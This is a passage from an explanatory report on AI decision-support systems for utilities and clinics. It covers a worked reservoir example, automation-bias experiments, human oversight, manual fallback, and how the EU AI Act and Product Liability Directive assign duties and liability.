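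A project led by Arizona State University comes closest to decision support. KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026) describes a planned system that would assess stresses on the grid, such as extreme weather or a change in demand, and offer solutions to operators. The researchers intend to work on it with operators.

Brookhaven National Laboratory will lead a three-year, $14.2 million project to build a model of the grid that can rapidly simulate the effects of connecting new customers. The laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* gives a target of 1 billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. The partners include the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA) (Harrington, 2026, *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation*). This is one large planning model, so it would be at most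 a component of a compound system.

The Energy Department's research goals include using AI to make decisions on grid connections up to 100 times faster, a February 2026 target listed by POWER Magazine. ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working together on machine learning. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) links this work to planning new connections. Such work could influence which customers get power first, but over months and years rather than during a storm. Research partnerships are weak evidence of use, and ERCOT's *Grid Research, Innovation, and Transformation* states that a partnership does not mean that the operator endorses the technology.

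### Flood warnings, emergency calls and clinics

Google's flood-warning system is closer to the reservoir example. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (Nevo, Morin and colleagues, 2022) describes its four parts. The first checks the readings from river gauges, the second forecasts the river level, the third works out which land that level would flood, and the fourth sends alerts. The second and third parts use machine learning.

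One of the mapping models learns from satellite images of past floods how high the river must be before each patch of land floods. Because its map is based on observed floods, it is a better choice than the reservoir's image generator. But if the previous step gives a river level that is too low, the map will show too little flooding.

During the 2021 monsoon, the system covered parts of India and Bangladesh where more than 350 million people live, and it sent more than 100 million alerts. Those figures don't measure how many people it helped. The system does not control gates or pumps, so residents and officials decide how to respond.

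In Copenhagen, a compound system monitored emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. A speech recogniser transcribed the call, and a second model used the text to classify whether the patient's heart had stopped. If the model detected a possible cardiac arrest, the dispatcher saw an alert on screen and decided how to respond.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether machine-learning alerts help emergency dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest in a randomised trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*. The software analysed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242. Dispatchers saw the alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random. Doctors later confirmed a cardiac arrest in 654 of the flagged calls, about one in eight. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests when they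 saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

The software found 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all calls, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working without it, but it also raised many more false alarms. Its higher sensitivity did not clearly improve the dispatchers' decisions, which a test of the two models alone would not have shown.

A more recent health care example had better results. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its patient records system. At set points in a visit, ordinary software sends the clinician's notes to a language model from OpenAI, which returns a green, yellow or red rating with comments. The clinician decides whether to change anything. This is a very simple compound system, with one AI model that handles only text.

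*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI and Penda carried out the study together, and both had an interest in a good result.

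### Someone has to choose the objective

The alert in Copenhagen had an obvious purpose, because everyone agrees that a dispatcher should recognise a cardiac arrest. Allocating a limited resource is harder, because a prediction alone does not determine who should get it. If a power company could repair only one of three lines this month, it would still have to decide which one, even if its model predicted their failure rates perfectly.

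| Line | Chance of failure | Customers cut off if it fails | Expected customers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| B | 4% | 3,000 | 120 |
| C | 2% | 200, including a hospital | 4 |

Even with a better model, a company's choice of what to repair would depend on its priorities. It would repair A to minimise failures, B to protect the most customers, or C if keeping the hospital running mattered most.

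Even a forecast of a single number involves a choice of this kind. Let s be the cost of each megawatt that a utility is short, and e the cost of each megawatt that it buys but does not need. The cheapest plan on average is to buy enough power to cover demand with probability

s / (s + e).

If a shortage costs $900 per megawatt-hour and a surplus costs $100, the utility should buy enough to cover 90% of possible outcomes. A model trained to minimise average squared error predicts the mean instead, which treats a shortage and a surplus as equally bad. The reservoir's language model made the same mistake when it planned for the central estimate of inflow.

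### An algorithm that used cost to measure need

The best-known case of a badly chosen objective comes from American health care and involved a single predictive model, not a compound system. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that helped a large hospital select patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and more appointments. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using the patient's race.

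Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically for consideration. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold. The researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if equally sick Black and White patients had been equally likely to be selected.

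The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But spending was lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so predicted costs understated their needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference in spending was about $1,800 a year.

Suppose, for example, that the health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition in one group of patients and $1,500 in another, and that patients qualify when their predicted cost reaches $6,000. Patients in the first group qualify with three conditions, while those in the second need four. A more accurate cost forecast would only apply that difference more precisely.

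To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's developer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

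A hospital that connected such a model to a language model could make the problem harder to see. If the interface labelled the score "need" instead of "predicted cost", nothing in the language model's input would reveal the error, and it could write a sensible explanation for each wrong selection.

### Three recommendations for one storm

The water authority's choice of objective also affects how much water it releases. The monitor described earlier permits 150 to 250 cubic metres per second, and the language model recommends a figure within that range. Suppose the authority scores the expected harm of three options from 0 to 10.

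A low release leaves less room if the storm exceeds the planning figure, so its flood score is high. A high release wastes drinking water that the town will need in summer. For farmers, a medium release is best, because it fills their irrigation ponds without flooding the fields by the river. The total harm of a release R is

H(R) = w₁ × flood damage + w₂ × loss of drinking water + w₃ × harm to farming,

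where the weights add up to 1. The last three columns of the table give the total when one concern has a weight of 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each.

| Release (m³/s) | Flood damage | Drinking water | Farming | Total, flood damage first | Total, drinking water first | Total, farming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 7.0 | **2.1** | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | **1.6** |
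| 250 | 1 | 9 | 6 | **2.3** | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The recommendation is 250 if flood damage matters most, 150 if drinking water does, and 200 if farming does. The forecast, the camera reading and the arithmetic are the same each time, and no component has made an error. The scores also depend partly on judgement, since someone had to decide how much loss of drinking water is as bad as a given amount of flooding.

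If the language model's only instruction in the operating rules is to "limit flooding while protecting supplies", the weight given to each goal depends on the model. Those weights may never appear in its output, and they may change with a new version. The authority's board could instead set the weights before the storm season and have an ordinary program calculate the totals, leaving the language model to explain the result. The weights would then go into the record with each recommendation.

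The board should also know how sensitive the recommended release is to the weights it chooses. If it divides the remaining weight equally between drinking water and farming, the recommended release changes from 200 to 250 once the weight on flood damage passes 0.625. A board that is unsure whether to set that weight at 0.6 or 0.65 therefore still has to choose between the two releases.

Some harms may be too serious to trade against others at any weight. The board can set limits for these, much as the data centres in Emerald AI's trials set floors for critical work. If it ruled out any release with a drinking-water score above 5, it could not choose a release of 250, and even the weights that put flood damage first would lead to a release of 200. But limits can conflict. If the planning figure for inflow were 375, the monitor would permit only a release of 250, which the drinking-water limit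 rules out. The board has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

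## Can the people in charge catch the system's mistakes?

After the board sets the weights and limits, the engineer on duty must still judge each recommendation. The reservoir system gives advice, so the models' mistakes affect the gates only if the engineer accepts them. This protection depends on how often people notice wrong advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for information oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that it can cause. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice, as when an engineer orders too small a release because the language model advised it. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an engineer overlooks a tree trunk drifting towards a gate because the vision model has no field for it.

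The experiments below come from medicine, not from utilities, and they mostly measure commission errors.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's advice unchanged, while the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

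Doctors given unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole effect came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among doctors who read the wrong advice.

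GPT-4o is now obsolete, but that matters less here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A bigger limitation is that the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had invented. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product that was wrong so often would probably lose its users' trust.

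Wrong advice can also pull a person's decision towards an error without replacing that decision entirely. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI estimate. The experts were more accurate with AI on average, but in about 7% of assessments wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

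Researchers measure the pull with a quantity called the weight of advice,

w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final decision. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose the engineer would have released 220 cubic metres per second, the system recommends 150, and the engineer settles on 185. The weight is (185 − 220) / (150 − 220) = 0.5. The authority's records would show that the engineer overruled the system, yet the system moved the decision by half the distance to its own figure. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

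### Reviews that worked

People also reject a lot of wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted observations. The researchers counted 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, or 0.2% of all observations. That percentage is low partly because the model was seldom wrong. The 12 cases were about a tenth of the wrong predictions, which is still a much better result than the radiologists had with the mammograms.

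Reviewers can do better with help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was averaged from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

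The traffic light would not help against an error that the rating models share, such as the wrong inflow forecast in the earlier example.

Explanations help people judge AI advice in some cases but not others. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists made 2,020 assessments with different forms of AI advice. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

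### Three outputs from one picture

Mistakes are also harder to catch when a system works in several modalities, because one mistake can appear in several forms. Suppose the reservoir's engineer orders a gate closed, but it jams half open. Spray hides the gap, so the vision model reports the gate as closed. The language model therefore underestimates the flow downstream and leaves the river road off its list of roads likely to flood. The system then describes the road as safe in its written reasons, shows it as dry on the map, and directs residents along it in the recorded warning.

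The engineer now reads, sees and hears the same conclusion, but all three versions come from one misread picture. Their agreement should reassure the engineer only to the extent that they would be unlikely to agree if the picture had been misread.

Agreement multiplies the odds that the reading is right by

P(agreement if the reading is right) / P(agreement if the reading is wrong).

The map, the text and the recording agree whether the vision model reads the gate correctly or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement is no evidence that the reading is correct. A flow gauge below the dam can provide that evidence. Suppose the vision model misreads a gate 3% of the time, and the gauge matches 98% of correct readings and 2% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 49, and a match lowers the chance that the gate was misread from 3% to about 0.06%.

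The reservoir case is based on reasoning rather than an experiment. The closest evidence is about citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer.

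In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when no source seemed to support the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so the questions that had them may also have been harder. Still, apparent support seems to make wrong advice more persuasive, and a matching map and recording could have the same effect.

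The authority could reduce the risk by labelling every output with the readings it was based on. If the map, the reasons and the recording's transcript were all labelled "gate 2 closed, camera 1, 00:40", the engineer could see that they came from the same reading and look at the picture.

### What the engineer needs in order to disagree

An engineer who suspects a mistake needs more than a button marked "reject".

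| Need | At the reservoir |
|---|---|
| Source data | The camera picture and the crew's original call, next to the models' readings of them |
| Path from data to recommendation | The readings and rules that the language model received, with times and versions |
| Uncertainty | The range of expected inflow, and any words the speech recogniser was unsure of |
| Alternatives | Other permitted releases, with the expected harm of each |
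| Time | Long enough to check a gauge and call a crew before the decision is due |
| Authority | A standing right to refuse without first asking a manager |

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision support tools in a power grid control room. It gives operators a set of plans for relieving overloaded lines instead of a single recommendation. But the radiologists' trouble with lists of diagnoses suggests that options alone are not enough to help people catch mistakes. If every option wrongly assumes that the jammed gate is closed, operators will not discover the mistake by choosing among them.

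Giving people enough time to check the system's recommendations is hard. If the system issued one every ten minutes and a proper check took 15, each hour's recommendations would take 90 minutes to check. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that pilots did not want to trust AI blindly but also rejected reviewing every recommendation. The authority could instead have the system issue a new recommendation only when the proposed release changes by a set amount, as long as someone keeps watching the gauges in between.

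Authority matters because people do not always refuse a recommendation they doubt. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment in which the participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The article contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice, so the habit is not universal. If a utility made its engineers justify every refusal but no acceptances, it would push them towards accepting.

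### Why a log does not explain the decision

Some utilities cannot reconstruct what their AI did, but even a complete log of every component would leave gaps. On the night of the jammed gate, the log might accurately show that the vision model reported "closed" at 00:40, the language model received the report at 00:41, and the engineer approved the map at 00:50.

The log would not show whether the gate reading affected the result. To find out, someone would have to run the language model again with the gate reading set to half open and see whether the river road appeared on the list. The log also would not show what was on the engineer's screen at 00:50, which other options the engineer considered, or why they accepted this one.

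The language model's written reasons do not fill these gaps, because the model generates them too, and they may not match how it reached its answer. Chanda and colleagues warn that even an answer that cites the sources a system retrieved may not reflect them.

An account of the decision therefore needs to connect the components' records with the human choice. It should identify the readings that would have changed the recommendation had they been different, the weights the board had set, the options on the screen, and the engineer's reason for accepting or refusing. The engineer can record that reason in a sentence at the time. An explanation written weeks later would be influenced by knowing how the storm ended.

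### Running without the system

The right to refuse has little value if the authority cannot operate without the system. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, urges US policymakers to make resilience a central aim of AI security policy. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), it cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours.

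The figure comes from a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training. SANS asked 696 people whether their critical processes could keep up safe production by hand for that long without central control systems (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Another 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know, so the survey does not show that 85% of sites would fail.

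The respondents may not have been the best people to ask. Zorz describes them as the people who would run the manual controls, but *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) describes them as industrial security professionals. Hinton also reports that seven vendors sponsored the survey and that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year. Water utilities may be better prepared. SANS reports elsewhere that 61% of water facilities had tested manual operation and confirmed that it worked without the usual control-room workstations, though this figure does not include the 48-hour condition.

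Losing an AI adviser is also a smaller problem than losing the control system. If the reservoir's language model failed, the gauges, cameras and gate motors would still work. The engineer would have to estimate the inflow, apply the operating rules and write the warning, while colleagues took calls from crews and drew the map. If this work needed three people at a time, a 48-hour storm would require twelve 12-hour shifts. An authority that had cut its staff because the system did this work might not have enough people to cover them.

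Staff also need to remember how to do the work. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. The medical experiments suggest that experienced staff also matter for reviewing advice. The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI.

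Regular use of a system could erode that experience. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* reports an experiment in which people's over-reliance on AI recommendations grew as they kept using them. This is indirect evidence, because people can rely more on advice without losing the ability to do without it. To measure lost skill, the authority could have its engineers manage replayed storms without the system every year and compare their decisions with those made before the system was introduced. The exercise would also give them practice.

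### Does human approval add control?

Supporters of human approval can point to the decisions that people improve. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, doctors corrected 110 of their own wrong answers after seeing the AI's, and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer nearly two-thirds of the time, so they were not simply approving its answers.

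But the results also show that AI can help a person more than the person helps the AI. On the 192 questions for which three doctors rated the sources, the system's answers were right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would probably have done slightly better by accepting every answer. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which doctors working with AI likewise did not clearly outperform AI alone. At a reservoir, human approval is useful less for improving average accuracy than for catching rare, dangerous errors, particularly those a person can detect from information the system lacks.

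Sceptics argue that approval can leave someone responsible without giving them much control. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system can shift a person's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility even when that person formally makes the final decision. An engineer with two minutes, no camera picture and no alternative plan would be easy to blame for a flood but could do little to prevent it. A legal duty of human oversight would not by itself change that.

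Both views can be right about different control rooms. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong. If engineers rejected 92% of the wrong ones, as the doctors did when no source seemed to support the AI, they would still accept errors in 0.4% of all recommendations. If they rejected 35%, they would accept errors in about 3.3%.

The authority can find out which figure is closer to its own by planting wrong recommendations in drills. Records from real storms can't show this, because an engineer who accepts every recommendation may be getting excellent advice or may have stopped checking. Some of the planted errors should start with a misread picture and appear in the map, the text and the recording, because engineers are most likely to believe those.

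## Which rules apply, and who answers for a fault between components?

When an engineer accepts wrong advice from the system, others have already helped shape it. Other companies supplied the models, an integrator (the firm that joins the components into one system) built the hand-offs between them, and the water authority decided to use the system. After a flood, residents will want to know which of these parties, including the engineer, has to answer for it.

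In the European Union, the main laws are the AI Act, which sets duties for those who make and use AI systems, and the Product Liability Directive, which gives injured people a right to compensation. The new Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, and the AI Act's main duties for infrastructure start a year later, so no court has yet applied these rules to a case like the reservoir's. The United States has voluntary guidance and several bills that Congress has not passed.

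### When does advice on water count as high-risk?

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. Its article on scope, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers both companies that market general-purpose AI models, such as the reservoir's language model, and those that supply AI systems. Model suppliers have had their own duties since August 2025, including documenting a model for the firms that build on it. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems and fall mainly on the firm that turns the models into a system.

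A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. Two entries could apply at the reservoir, one covering safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and the other covering systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch emergency services.

The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards that companies need were late. A system already in use on that date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The 2030 deadline comes from the article on older systems, although the law firm Cooley lists it as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in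 general. A public water authority that installs a new high-risk system in 2028 would have to comply from the start.

Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if the provider intends it to avert or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure can endanger them. The legislators excluded systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or better performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The reservoir's operating rules require the language model to limit flooding, and a recommendation that is far too low could flood the town. On the wording of the Act alone, the system looks like a safety component.

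Fewer systems would qualify as high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In infrastructure, a safety component would have to protect its physical integrity directly. Tools that only inform, support or optimise would not count.

The draft has two further conditions. The water entry covers drinking water and waste water, so a dam that only controls floods would be outside it. A national government must also have designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same AI system is outside the entry if an operator without that status uses it, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out, though the people downstream may face the same danger.

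The European Commission also gives examples, and those closest to the reservoir come from water and electricity.

| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
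| Detecting unusual grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | None stated |
| Detecting unusual grid data for an operator to check | No | Only adds to the information behind a decision |
| Warning a control room of a likely power cut | No | One precaution among several, and not essential |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |

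The two entries on unusual grid data describe nearly the same tool but give opposite results. The entry on grid imbalances is also hard to reconcile with the amended Act. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction in that case could affect grid stability and disturb the electricity supply, which is close to the Act's test of whether a failure endangers people. The Commission may still change the examples, because it published the draft on 19 May, before the legislators adopted the Act's final wording.

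In principle, the engineer's approval does not take the system off the list, because the Commission's general rule is that human involvement does not change what a system is for. Yet the Commission leaves out the power-cut warning partly because the control room decides what to do about it.

The Commission would consider whether an independent system could prevent the harm, so the monitor that rejects dangerous releases makes the language model's advice less likely to be high-risk. The monitor consists of a few pages of fixed rules written by people, so it is probably not an AI system under the AI Act. The Act might therefore impose no duties on the monitor, even though it protects the town.

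A supplier could reasonably argue for either classification. The guidelines will not settle the matter. Their general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The water authority does not have to wait for it, because it can demand a system that meets the high-risk requirements in its purchase contract. The Commission notes that a critical entity can do this without revealing its status.

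### Can a single component fall outside?

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems whose purpose is on the list but whose role is minor. A provider can claim the exemption for a system that does a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data, or that prepares for someone's assessment, such as by indexing files. Systems that improve work a person has already finished, or that look for patterns in past decisions, can also qualify. The Commission would not extend the exemption to a tool that sorts material into "useful" and "less useful", because the sorting influences the assessment itself. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

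The reservoir's speech recogniser does the sort of work the exemption covers, because it turns calls into text without judging them. The language model makes a specific recommendation, which puts it outside the exemption. In the Commission's view, a tool that does this plays a decisive role even if a person takes the decision.

A supplier might try to avoid the high-risk duties by selling the recogniser, the forecaster and the language model as three separate products. The Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences the decision, and none could keep an exemption of its own. Only separable parts whose output does not influence the decision could stay outside the high-risk duties. The forecaster would not qualify because the recommended release depends on its figures.

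This rule would have mattered for the Copenhagen system for detecting cardiac arrests during emergency calls. The Commission places a tool that only transcribes emergency calls outside the dispatch entry, but treats one that also alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency as high-risk, even if both use the same speech recogniser.

Small differences in purpose also matter in disaster response. The Commission would exempt a system that interprets flood or wildfire risk in advance to help a commander decide where to place crews, but a wildfire system that clearly recommends how to allocate staff would be high-risk. If the water authority extended its system to recommend where to send rescue boats, the dispatch entry would probably cover it, and that entry doesn't require the operator to be a critical entity.

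A provider that uses the exemption has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Cooley reports that the Commission proposed dropping the registration, but that Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form. A provider that decides its product is not a safety component has neither duty, because the product is not on the list. This second route matters more for utilities. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little practical use in infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a dam or a grid does more than a minor task. The database will therefore be a poor guide to how many advisory tools utilities use.

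The flood map and the spoken warning are probably not high-risk on their own, because they inform residents rather than dispatch emergency services. But Article 50(2) already applies to them, and it requires providers to mark synthetic images and audio so that software can recognise them as artificial. Under the amended Act, providers of systems marketed before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and newer systems had no grace period. (The summary table in DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2027, but its own text and the Regulation both give 2026.) The mark would show that a machine drew the map and spoke the warning, but not that the two disagreed about the river road.

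### Who has which duties?

If an integrator built the reservoir system, the authority bought it, and it is high-risk, the main duties would divide as follows.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the language model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; give the integrator the information and technical access they have agreed in writing |
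| Integrator | Provider of the system | Manage risks, test, keep technical documentation, build in logs and human oversight, write instructions, report serious incidents |
| Water authority | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people with authority to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, tell the provider about serious incidents |

Under these duties, the integrator is responsible for the fault in the original storm, when the interface dropped the range from the inflow forecast. The integrator is responsible for the risks of the complete system, so it should have identified and tested that hand-off. It could not defend itself by citing the forecaster's good record on its own.

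If the authority assembles the system itself, it is both provider and deployer and has the duties in both rows. Article 25 can also make a buyer a provider, even if the buyer never meant to become one. For example, if the authority bought a general office assistant and used it to recommend releases, it would have changed the assistant's purpose. If that change made the assistant high-risk, the authority would become its provider.

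Under the July amendments, the original supplier must in that case hand over the documentation needed to check compliance, disclose known limitations and ways of failing, and give access for testing. But it has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier could include that prohibition in its standard terms, and the authority would then have the duties of a provider without the information to fulfil them.

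A separate rule in the same article may limit the damage. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it must agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give. This rule has no opt-out for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. It exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. The European Union also made breaches of either rule punishable by the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

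DLA Piper advises companies to use these contracts to settle who handles testing, logs, model updates, failures and audits. A contract for a compound system should also specify the fields in each hand-off, because every supplier in the reservoir example could have met a contract that covered only its own component. One clause could require the forecaster to output a central estimate, a range, the hours covered and a mark for missing data, and another could require the integrator to pass on all four.

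The provider and the deployer also divide responsibility for human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and reject or stop its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of wrong advice that reviewers must catch, although reviewers in experiments have varied widely in how much they caught.

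Before using high-risk AI, public bodies usually have to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. A benefits office that uses AI to check claims has to do this. The Act exempts infrastructure systems, so the water authority would not have to examine whether its choice of weights harms farmers more than townspeople.

Enforcement is also split between regulators. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, under the amended Act, many systems whose model comes from the same company, but national authorities still supervise the infrastructure systems listed in Annex III. If the language model misread a forecast because of both a weakness in the model and a badly designed field, the two regulators would each see part of the cause. The Act requires them to cooperate, but they would need the same record of the hand-off to reach the same conclusion.

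### Who pays if every part met its specification?

Fines do not compensate anyone, so a resident whose house floods would have to make a claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes claims about software easier. It treats software, including AI run in the cloud, as a product and the developer as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

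The resident must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the product will foreseeably interact with other products connected to it. A system can therefore be defective even if each of its six components meets its specification.

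The Directive allows claims against the manufacturer of the whole product and against the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product unsafe. In the reservoir example, who could owe compensation depends on how the range went missing.

| What happened | Who could be liable under the Directive | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator's interface had no field for the range | Integrator | The design of the whole system was unsafe |
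| An update to the forecaster silently removed the range, and the interface did not check for it | Forecaster's supplier and integrator | A defective component and a system that did not detect the fault |
| The authority's own staff later removed the field | Water authority | A substantial change can make the person responsible for it a manufacturer |
| The range arrived and the engineer ignored it | Probably nobody | The product worked; a claim for negligence under national law may be possible |

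If only the interface was at fault, the forecaster's supplier has a good defence. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The defence is weaker if the supplier knew that customers were using only the central estimate and did not warn them, because the resident could then argue that the forecaster itself lacked a necessary warning.

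If two companies are liable for the same damage, the resident can claim the full amount from either, and the company that pays can try to recover a share from the other. The companies can agree by contract how to divide the cost, but they cannot remove the resident's claim. The engineer's acceptance of the advice would not reduce the integrator's liability, as long as the defect also helped cause the flood.

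A householder would find it hard to prove a defect in a chain of models. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, which could include a duty under the AI Act. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The company can rebut these presumptions, and an integrator could do so more easily if it had kept the exact messages passed between components rather than only the final recommendation.

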